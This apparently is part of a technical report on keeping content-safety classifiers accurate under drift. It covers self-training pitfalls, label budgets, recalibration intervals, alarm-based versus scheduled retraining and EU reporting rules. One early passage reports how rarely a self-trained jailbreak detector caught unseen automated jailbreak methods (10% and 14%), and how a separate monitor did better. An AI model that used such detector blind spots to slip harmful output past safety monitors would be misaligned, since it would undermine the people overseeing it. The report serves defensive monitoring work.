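Self-training helps when the classifier already labels most of the new material correctly. Suppose adversaries reword 200 harmful items a day and the classifier catches 95% of them. The next version trains on 190 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, and will probably learn to catch the rest. If the classifier catches only 30%, the next version trains on 60 correct labels and 140 wrong ones, and will probably learn that the new wording is harmless.

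Piet and colleagues found attacks of the second kind when they tested the self-trained detector on two automated attack methods that did not appear in its data. Of the attacks that produced a harmful reply, the detector caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other. If such attacks had become common, about nine in ten would have entered the training data as harmless. A separate monitor, which looked for harmful replies and checked whether the same wrapper worked with other requests, caught 51% and 79%, so it could find examples for experts to label.

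Low prevalence is an even bigger problem. About 17% of the prompts in the study were jailbreaks, so at a false-positive rate of 1%, about 95% of flagged prompts were jailbreaks. Prevalence is much lower in the running example, so if that classifier retrained on its own flags, eleven out of twelve of its "harmful" labels would be wrong.

Malware detection has the same problem. *LFreeDA* (2025) describes it as "self-poisoning", in which errors spread rapidly when software changes a lot. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, reduce the risk by having analysts label a few informative programs at each update and retraining the detector on them first. The retrained detector then labels the programs it is confident about, with separate confidence cut-offs for malware and harmless software so that the rarer class isn't underrepresented.

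This combination reduced expert labelling by up to 90% while performing about as well as labelling every program. The order should carry over to safety classifiers, because it corrects the worst mistakes before the classifier can copy them. The 90% reduction probably won't, since no moderation team labels all its traffic to begin with.

### Testing a repair on unused labels

A repair scores higher on the labels used to fit it than on new ones, because it has adapted to their quirks and mistakes. Picking the best of several repairs also inflates its score. Suppose a team tries ten repairs that all have a true recall of 80% and scores each on the same 47 harmful items. The best will score about 89% by luck. The team therefore needs a separate set of labels to measure how well the chosen repair works.

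The test labels for a self-trained classifier must also come from a source other than the classifier. If its own verdicts are used as the test labels, its misses count as correct and its measured recall is always 100%.

A team can test whether a repair is an improvement in the same way as it tests a new version of a judge, by having experts label only items on which the old and new versions disagree. In the earlier example, rewording reduced recall to 78%, so the classifier catches 780 of 1,000 harmful items a day. Suppose the repaired version newly flags 1,500 items a day, 120 of them harmful, and newly passes 1,000, 10 of them harmful. It then catches 110 more harmful items a day, which raises recall to 89%, and adds a net 390 false flags. Experts who labelled 200 random items from each group would find about 16 harmful ones in the first and 2 in the second, and would estimate a gain of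 about 110 harmful items a day, give or take 60.

That test takes 400 labels, or under seven hours of work. It can't measure recall itself because it leaves out harm that both versions miss, so that figure has to come from the random audit.

### What the two studies imply about label needs

Sandoval and Topcu's results suggest that each episode of drift requires 600 to 1,500 labels, while Piet and colleagues' results suggest that a month of labelling at the start is enough, with none afterwards. The difference comes partly from the kind of drift. New categories of harm required new labels, whereas variations on familiar jailbreaks were similar enough for the old detector to label them correctly.

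The studies also count labels differently. The 600 labels for a typical repair include 300 for testing. Piet and colleagues count only training labels, but they had labels for the whole ten months, which they used to confirm that self-training had worked and to hold the false-positive rate at exactly 0.1% or 0.3%. An operator who followed the same procedure without those labels might not know whether the detector was improving or getting worse by training on its own mistakes.

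Self-training can therefore replace some of the labels for fitting a repair but none of those for testing it. The size of a test is better judged by its number of harmful items than by its total number of labels. About 50 harmful items were too few to judge a five-point tolerance reliably, and measuring a recall of 80% to within five points takes about 246. If one item in six is harmful, as in the simulated repairs, finding that many takes about 1,500 random labels. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it takes about 246,000, so an operator whose harmful items are rare has to rely on weighted samples and on comparisons between versions.

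## How often to recalibrate

A team can recalibrate on fixed dates, when a monitor raises an alarm, or when the team knows of an upcoming change that will affect the classifier. Each trigger suits a different kind of drift.

| Trigger | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Slow drift that monitors don't detect | Uses labels even when nothing has changed |
| Alarm | Large, sudden changes | Often late or false when harm is rare |
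| Known event | Changes that the operator makes or expects | No help with changes that nobody announces |

### Known events

An operator usually knows in advance about a new model, a new rule or a launch in another country, so it can collect labels before the change reaches users. Waiting for the next scheduled recalibration can lead to many more wrong flags. In the running example, if a model update three weeks before that date raised false positives fifteenfold, as in Shire and Kim's worst case, the classifier would wrongly flag about 3 million extra items.

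A new model doesn't always require a repair, though. In seven of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate changed by less than a factor of two. Without collecting new labels, the team can rescore its stored harmless items and rerun its gold set, then repair the classifier only if the results have changed.

A new policy always changes some correct labels. In the earlier example, where a new rule bans 500 more items a day, the classifier misses 400 of them from the first day. Experts can relabel the gold set and look for newly banned content while the old rule still applies, so the new threshold and the new rule take effect together.

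A new market is harder to calibrate for because the team may have no labelled items in the language. The team can start with the score correction it uses elsewhere and have fluent reviewers label a few hundred local items. Until it has enough labels to set a local threshold, it can send items from a wider range of scores to human review.

With external events, such as an election or the publication of a new jailbreak, the team knows that traffic may change but not how. It therefore makes sense to collect extra audit labels before deciding on a repair.

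### The square-root rule

When drift is unannounced, the team has to choose how often to recalibrate. The longer it waits, the more mistakes the outdated classifier makes, but each recalibration costs money. In the simplest model of this tradeoff, a recalibration costs *C*, and the daily loss from drift starts at zero and grows by *a* each day until the next recalibration.

Over an interval of T days, the losses add up to about aT²/2. Adding the cost of one recalibration and dividing by T gives the average cost per day:

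C/T + aT/2.

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + a/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2C/a).

Suppose a recalibration costs $9,000, for 29 hours of expert labelling at $100 an hour and $6,100 of engineering. Suppose also that each miss costs $10 and the classifier misses one more item each day than the day before, so a is $10. The best interval is then √1,800, or about 42 days, and recall falls from 90% to about 86% over that time. The average cost is $424 a day, half for recalibrations and half for the extra misses. If drift were four times as fast, the best interval would halve to 21 days and the daily cost would double.

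These prices are invented, but the result isn't very sensitive to them. An interval twice or half as long as the best one costs only 25% more per day. Because the best interval depends on the square root of the drift speed, the team could misjudge that speed by a factor of four and still pay at most 25% more.

When harm is rare, even a rough estimate of how fast recall falls is hard to get, because measuring recall takes so many labels. A method that needs fewer labels is to run old versions of the classifier on harmful items that experts have confirmed since, and compare how many each version catches. Confirmed items aren't a random sample of harm, so this shows roughly how fast the classifier is getting worse but doesn't measure its recall. The jailbreak detector in Piet and colleagues' study lost about 5 points of recall in nine months. At that rate, and with the same prices, the best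 interval would be about 96 days.

### When losses don't grow steadily

Drift often comes in jumps. If jumps arrive at random and their effects persist, the formula still gives the best fixed interval, with *a* equal to the average jump size divided by the average time between jumps. For example, jumps that average $420 a day and arrive 42 days apart on average give the same *a* of $10.

In that case, recalibrating after an alarm can cost less than recalibrating on a fixed schedule, because the team repairs the classifier only after a jump. With instant, error-free alarms, the average cost would be $214 a day instead of $424. Each day of delay adds $10 to that average, so the alarm is cheaper only if it goes off within three weeks of the jump. A jump of $420 a day means 42 more misses a day, which lowers recall to about 86%. The CUSUM test in the section on detection took about eight weeks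 to detect a fall to 85%, so the fixed schedule would cost less.

The alarm works better when sudden drops in recall are larger and rarer. If recall fell to 80% once every 100 days, the same test would detect the drop in 2.6 weeks on average, and the daily cost would be about $270. However, that test needs 50 random harmful items a week, and finding them at a prevalence of 0.1% takes about 50,000 labels. Those labels would cost far more than the alarm would save.

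Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift*, analyze mathematically when to spend a limited training budget if the world changes suddenly and each new state lasts for a random time. Training at full capacity immediately after a change and then stopping is the best policy only if a state that has already lasted a long time has less time left, on average, than a new one.

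Some attacks follow the opposite pattern. If most tricks disappear within days but a few last for months, one that has survived for two weeks will probably last much longer. It can then be better to save some of the budget until a trick has proved durable. The theory assumes that training data for the new state are available immediately, which is optimistic when experts have to find and label the examples.

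Losses can also level off. If the extra loss in the $9,000 example stopped growing at $300 a day, never recalibrating would cost less than any fixed schedule. Losses can instead accelerate if attackers share a working trick and its use doubles every week. One extra miss a day would become 64 a day after six weeks, and a team that assumed steady growth would respond too late.

### Why fixed schedules can beat alarms

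*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a schedule with retraining in response to an alarm, using 3,933 simulated runs. In the main experiments, each run was a stream of 10,000 artificial items in which the correct labels changed at the halfway point, and the system could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times. One policy retrained at equal intervals. Another retrained when the error rate over the last 200 items exceeded 27%, and a third when ADWIN, the test that compares older and newer results, detected a change.

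The table shows average accuracy after the change for models that stayed frozen between retrains.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did best under abrupt and gradual drift. It did worst of the three methods under recurring drift, where the correct labels switched back and forth every 1,000 items. It trailed the error threshold by 4 points there, but that gap could be due to chance. Dasari also tested network-intrusion records and loan data. After an abrupt change in the network data, the schedule beat ADWIN by 27 points, but on only three versions of the data. On the loan data, the schedule led under all three kinds of drift.

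The alarms did badly partly because false alarms used up the retraining budget. When retraining was fast, the error-threshold policy retrained the model an average of 11.7 times before an abrupt change and never after it. ADWIN, by contrast, used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift because errors rose too slowly to trigger it.

When each retrain took effect only after 520 items, the system couldn't start another during that time, which limited the false alarms. Under abrupt drift, the error-threshold policy now retrained 4.2 times after the change, and its accuracy rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, slightly above the fixed schedule's average. Much of the schedule's advantage might therefore disappear if a team limited how often an alarm could trigger a retrain.

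Dasari also found evidence that alarms are unreliable when positives are rare. In a dataset of card transactions where 3.5% were fraudulent, ADWIN used up its whole budget before the midpoint in 51 of 54 trial settings. Dasari counted all of these alarms as false, but the data was real, so some may have been responses to actual changes in fraud patterns. The dataset also failed a suitability check, so Dasari left it out of the main comparison. Still, harm in the running example is 35 times rarer than fraud in that dataset, which is a good reason to test an alarm on past traffic before letting it trigger repairs.

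The study used simple linear models and data unrelated to content safety, and every correct label arrived immediately after the prediction. Under those conditions, models that learned from each new item did about as well without any retraining. A moderation team can't learn from every item this way, because it labels a tiny share of its traffic and often has to wait for the labels. Dasari expects such delays to make alarms perform even worse. The results are decent evidence against relying on alarms alone, but they don't show how long the interval should be for a safety classifier.

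### Repairs that take too long

A schedule can also fail if each repair takes longer than the interval. In Dasari's runs with 20 scheduled retrains, one was due every 500 items, but the slowest took 520. The system skipped every other retrain, so it made only about 10. A team that plans to recalibrate every three weeks will have the same problem if experts need three weeks to return labels and engineers need another week to test a repair.

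In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) studied delays in a more cautious system. Most alarm-based systems retrain after every alarm, but this one does not.

1. After an alarm, it retrains the model only if enough labels have arrived and accuracy has fallen by at least a set amount.
2. If either condition fails, it alerts staff and keeps the old model running.
3. It gives a retrained model a fifth of the traffic at first, then all of it.
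4. If the new model does worse in either trial, it restores the old one. This is called a rollback.

With the study's default settings, a full cycle takes about 6,390 items, including 3,700 for the two trials. If the next change comes sooner, the new model is already out of date when its trials end. The system beat immediate retraining on two of the three data streams with long enough gaps between changes. It lost on three of four streams where changes came too quickly, and the difference on the fourth was too small to show which did better. One of the two wins became a loss with a different learning algorithm, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

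A moderation team can likewise compare the number of days a repair takes with the number of days between changes in attackers' methods. If labelling, fitting, testing and a trial on live traffic take 30 days in total, the team can't keep up with attackers who change their methods every two weeks. Shortening the cycle, for example by preparing reviewers and test sets in advance, would help more than scheduling more repairs.

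### When retraining is worth the cost

Most alarms don't factor in the cost of the update they trigger. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that forecasts whether the benefit of retraining will exceed its cost.

1. It records how often several past models were wrong on data from later periods.
2. A simple regression uses this history to predict the error rate of the current model, and of models the team hasn't trained yet, in each future period.
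3. The method simulates the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model, including mistakes and later retrains.
4. It recommends retraining if the 95th percentile of the simulated costs is lower with a retrain than without one.

The method had the lowest overall cost on six of seven datasets, and an earlier cost-based method did slightly better on the seventh. The gains ranged from under 0.1% on a set of restaurant and hotel reviews to 18% on wildlife photographs. On the electricity price dataset, the method retrained 2.5 times on average when the cost of retraining was low and 0.1 times when it was high. The ADWIN alarms triggered the same number of retrains in both cases, because their settings don't depend on cost.

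When retraining was cheap, the forecasting method still fell well short of the best possible schedule, which averaged 5.6 retrains on the electricity data. The method also needs the error rates of past models, and the main tests used seven earlier periods of labelled data. A team trying to detect rare harms would have trouble measuring those error rates accurately. Forecasts based on past drift are also unlikely to anticipate a new kind of attack.

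Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of retrains in the best schedule:

number of retrains ≤ T − √(α/L),

where T is the number of periods, α is the cost of a retrain, and L is the most that training one period later can change the loss per period. With a cost of $9,000 and a daily change of $10, the square root is 30, so no retrain can pay for itself within 30 days. The limit is much less informative over a year, when it allows 335 retrains, compared with about nine under the square-root rule.

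Sadeghian and colleagues compared their three-response system with six other policies on 13 streams, counting each retrain as equivalent to a set number of mistakes. When a retrain counted as one mistake, the policies that retrained frequently did best on nearly every stream, although the researchers had expected their own system to do best throughout. When a retrain counted as far more mistakes, their system beat fixed-schedule retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and no retraining on the same four streams.

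| Stream | Cost range where the three-response system won, in mistakes per retrain |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with corrupted data followed by drift | 41–1,013 |
| Forest cover types | 146–1,706 |
| Forest cover types, with added gradual drift | 162–1,984 |
| Electricity prices, with added abrupt drift | 237–961 |

Retraining freely was better below these ranges, and doing nothing was better above them. The $9,000 recalibration costs as much as 900 misses, which is inside all four ranges. The system still might not beat either alternative on a large platform, because the four streams have only 45,000 to 581,000 items, less than a day of traffic in the running example, and a retrain that improves decisions on more items can justify a higher cost.

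The system's cautious design did prevent some unnecessary retraining. On the electricity data with added abrupt drift, it retrained the model twice on average before the change, compared with 17 times for alarm-triggered retraining. But when the penalty for each retrain was small, removing the trials, which also removed the rollbacks, increased correct predictions minus penalties on 11 of 13 streams. The trials delayed or rejected many models that would have been improvements.

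This result is weak evidence against testing a repaired safety classifier. The study counted every mistake equally, but one bad update to a classifier that screens for weapons instructions could do far more harm than a week's delay. A team can also avoid much of the delay by testing repairs on stored expert labels before deploying them. The study covers only tabular data with a fixed label delay, and ten of the 21 settings it varied helped on one group of data streams and hurt on another, so a team should test any such settings on its own past traffic.

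### Reporting dates under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires regular reports on error rates but sets no schedule for recalibration. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, online services must report on their moderation at least once a year, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. The largest platforms and search engines must report at least every six months and undergo an independent audit at least once a year. Small companies are generally exempt from the yearly report.

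*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires the largest platforms to report for January to June and for July to December, and other platforms to report for the calendar year. All of them must publish within two months of the end of the period. They must give accuracy, precision and recall separately for each moderation system.

In 2023, Wei and colleagues objected that the law required "accuracy" without stating which data or reference labels to use. The regulation's instructions now name three measures, but they still don't cover how to choose the items or who should label them. They also specify recall "for automatically removed content", which makes no sense if taken literally, because recall depends on harmful content that the system didn't remove.

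These reports come too late for an operator to use them to decide when to recalibrate. A fault that begins in January may not appear in a report until the end of August. An operator recalibrating every 42 days would also do so about four times per half-year, so one reported figure would average several versions of the system. An operator that stores each expert label with its date and classifier version can use the same labels for the report and for its own monitoring.

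Some companies measure harm on shorter cycles. Pinterest estimates its prevalence every day and Meta reports it every quarter, but these are not schedules for recalibrating classifiers. Sangfor, the security company in the previous section, updates its classifier whenever staff confirm a new kind of threat.

### A one-year plan

The following plan for the running example uses the 42-day interval, or about nine repairs a year. It allows two minutes per label instead of the one minute assumed so far, because items near the threshold take longer to judge.

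| Use | Labels | Hours | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial calibration | 1,500 | 50 | A judgment: 1,000 to fit the score map and 500 to test it |
| Weekly audit, 200 × 52 | 10,400 | 347 | A judgment: enough to measure precision roughly each week |
| Nine repairs, 870 each | 7,830 | 261 | The interval formula with invented costs, and the average repair in Sandoval and Topcu's simulation |
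| Total | 19,730 | 658 | |

That is about 13 hours of expert time a week. If two people judged every item and a third settled disagreements, the work would take about 28 hours. If drift were four times as fast, the team would need about 17 repairs and 26,700 labels, an increase of 35%.

The repairs are the least certain part of the plan, because harmful items were far more common in Sandoval and Topcu's simulation than in the running example. Here, 870 random items would probably include only one harmful item. The team would have to find the rest in review queues, user reports and the weekly audits, but these sources contain few of the harmful items that the classifier confidently misses.

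It also makes sense to hold some repairs in reserve. The team could schedule six, about 61 days apart, and keep three for known events and confirmed alarms. By the formula, the longer interval raises the average daily cost by only about 7%. After an alarm, the team should collect extra labels and make a repair only if they confirm a problem. This would stop false alarms from using up the budget as they did in Dasari's runs, although none of the three retraining studies tested a mixed policy like this.

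If the 200 weekly audit labels all go to randomly chosen flagged items, experts will find about 17 harmful ones. The margin of error on precision is

1.96 × √(0.083 × 0.917 / 200) ≈ 3.8 percentage points.

With one week of labels, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points even if precision were 90%. Combining 13 weeks of labels narrows it to about 1 point, which is enough to notice if prevalence doubles and precision rises to 15%.

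But no number of labels on flagged items can measure recall, because flagged items include none of the classifier's misses. If adversaries reworded a fifth of harmful items, as in the earlier example, recall would fall by 12 points. Experts would then find about 14 harmful items in the weekly sample instead of 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Moving all 200 weekly labels to random passed items would not solve the problem, because experts would find only about one miss a year, with a 35% chance of finding none. The standing audit described in the section on detection labels 1,000 random passed items a day and can detect a fall in recall to 80% within a quarter. However, it takes 365,000 labels a year, more than 18 times as many as this plan.

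A team that can't run that audit can use an LLM judge to watch for an increase in misses. Each week, the judge labels 100,000 random passed items, and experts read the ones it marks as harmful. If the judge wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items and detects half of the classifier's misses, experts will read about 105 items, including five real misses. They could read these instead of labelling half of the weekly flagged items, which would widen the margin of error on precision from about 4 points to 5.

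If the judge also recognised half of the newly missed items in the rewording example, the number of confirmed misses would rise from about five a week to 11. The team would probably notice within a month. The count would still leave out misses the judge doesn't recognise, so it could give an upper limit on recall but not an estimate.
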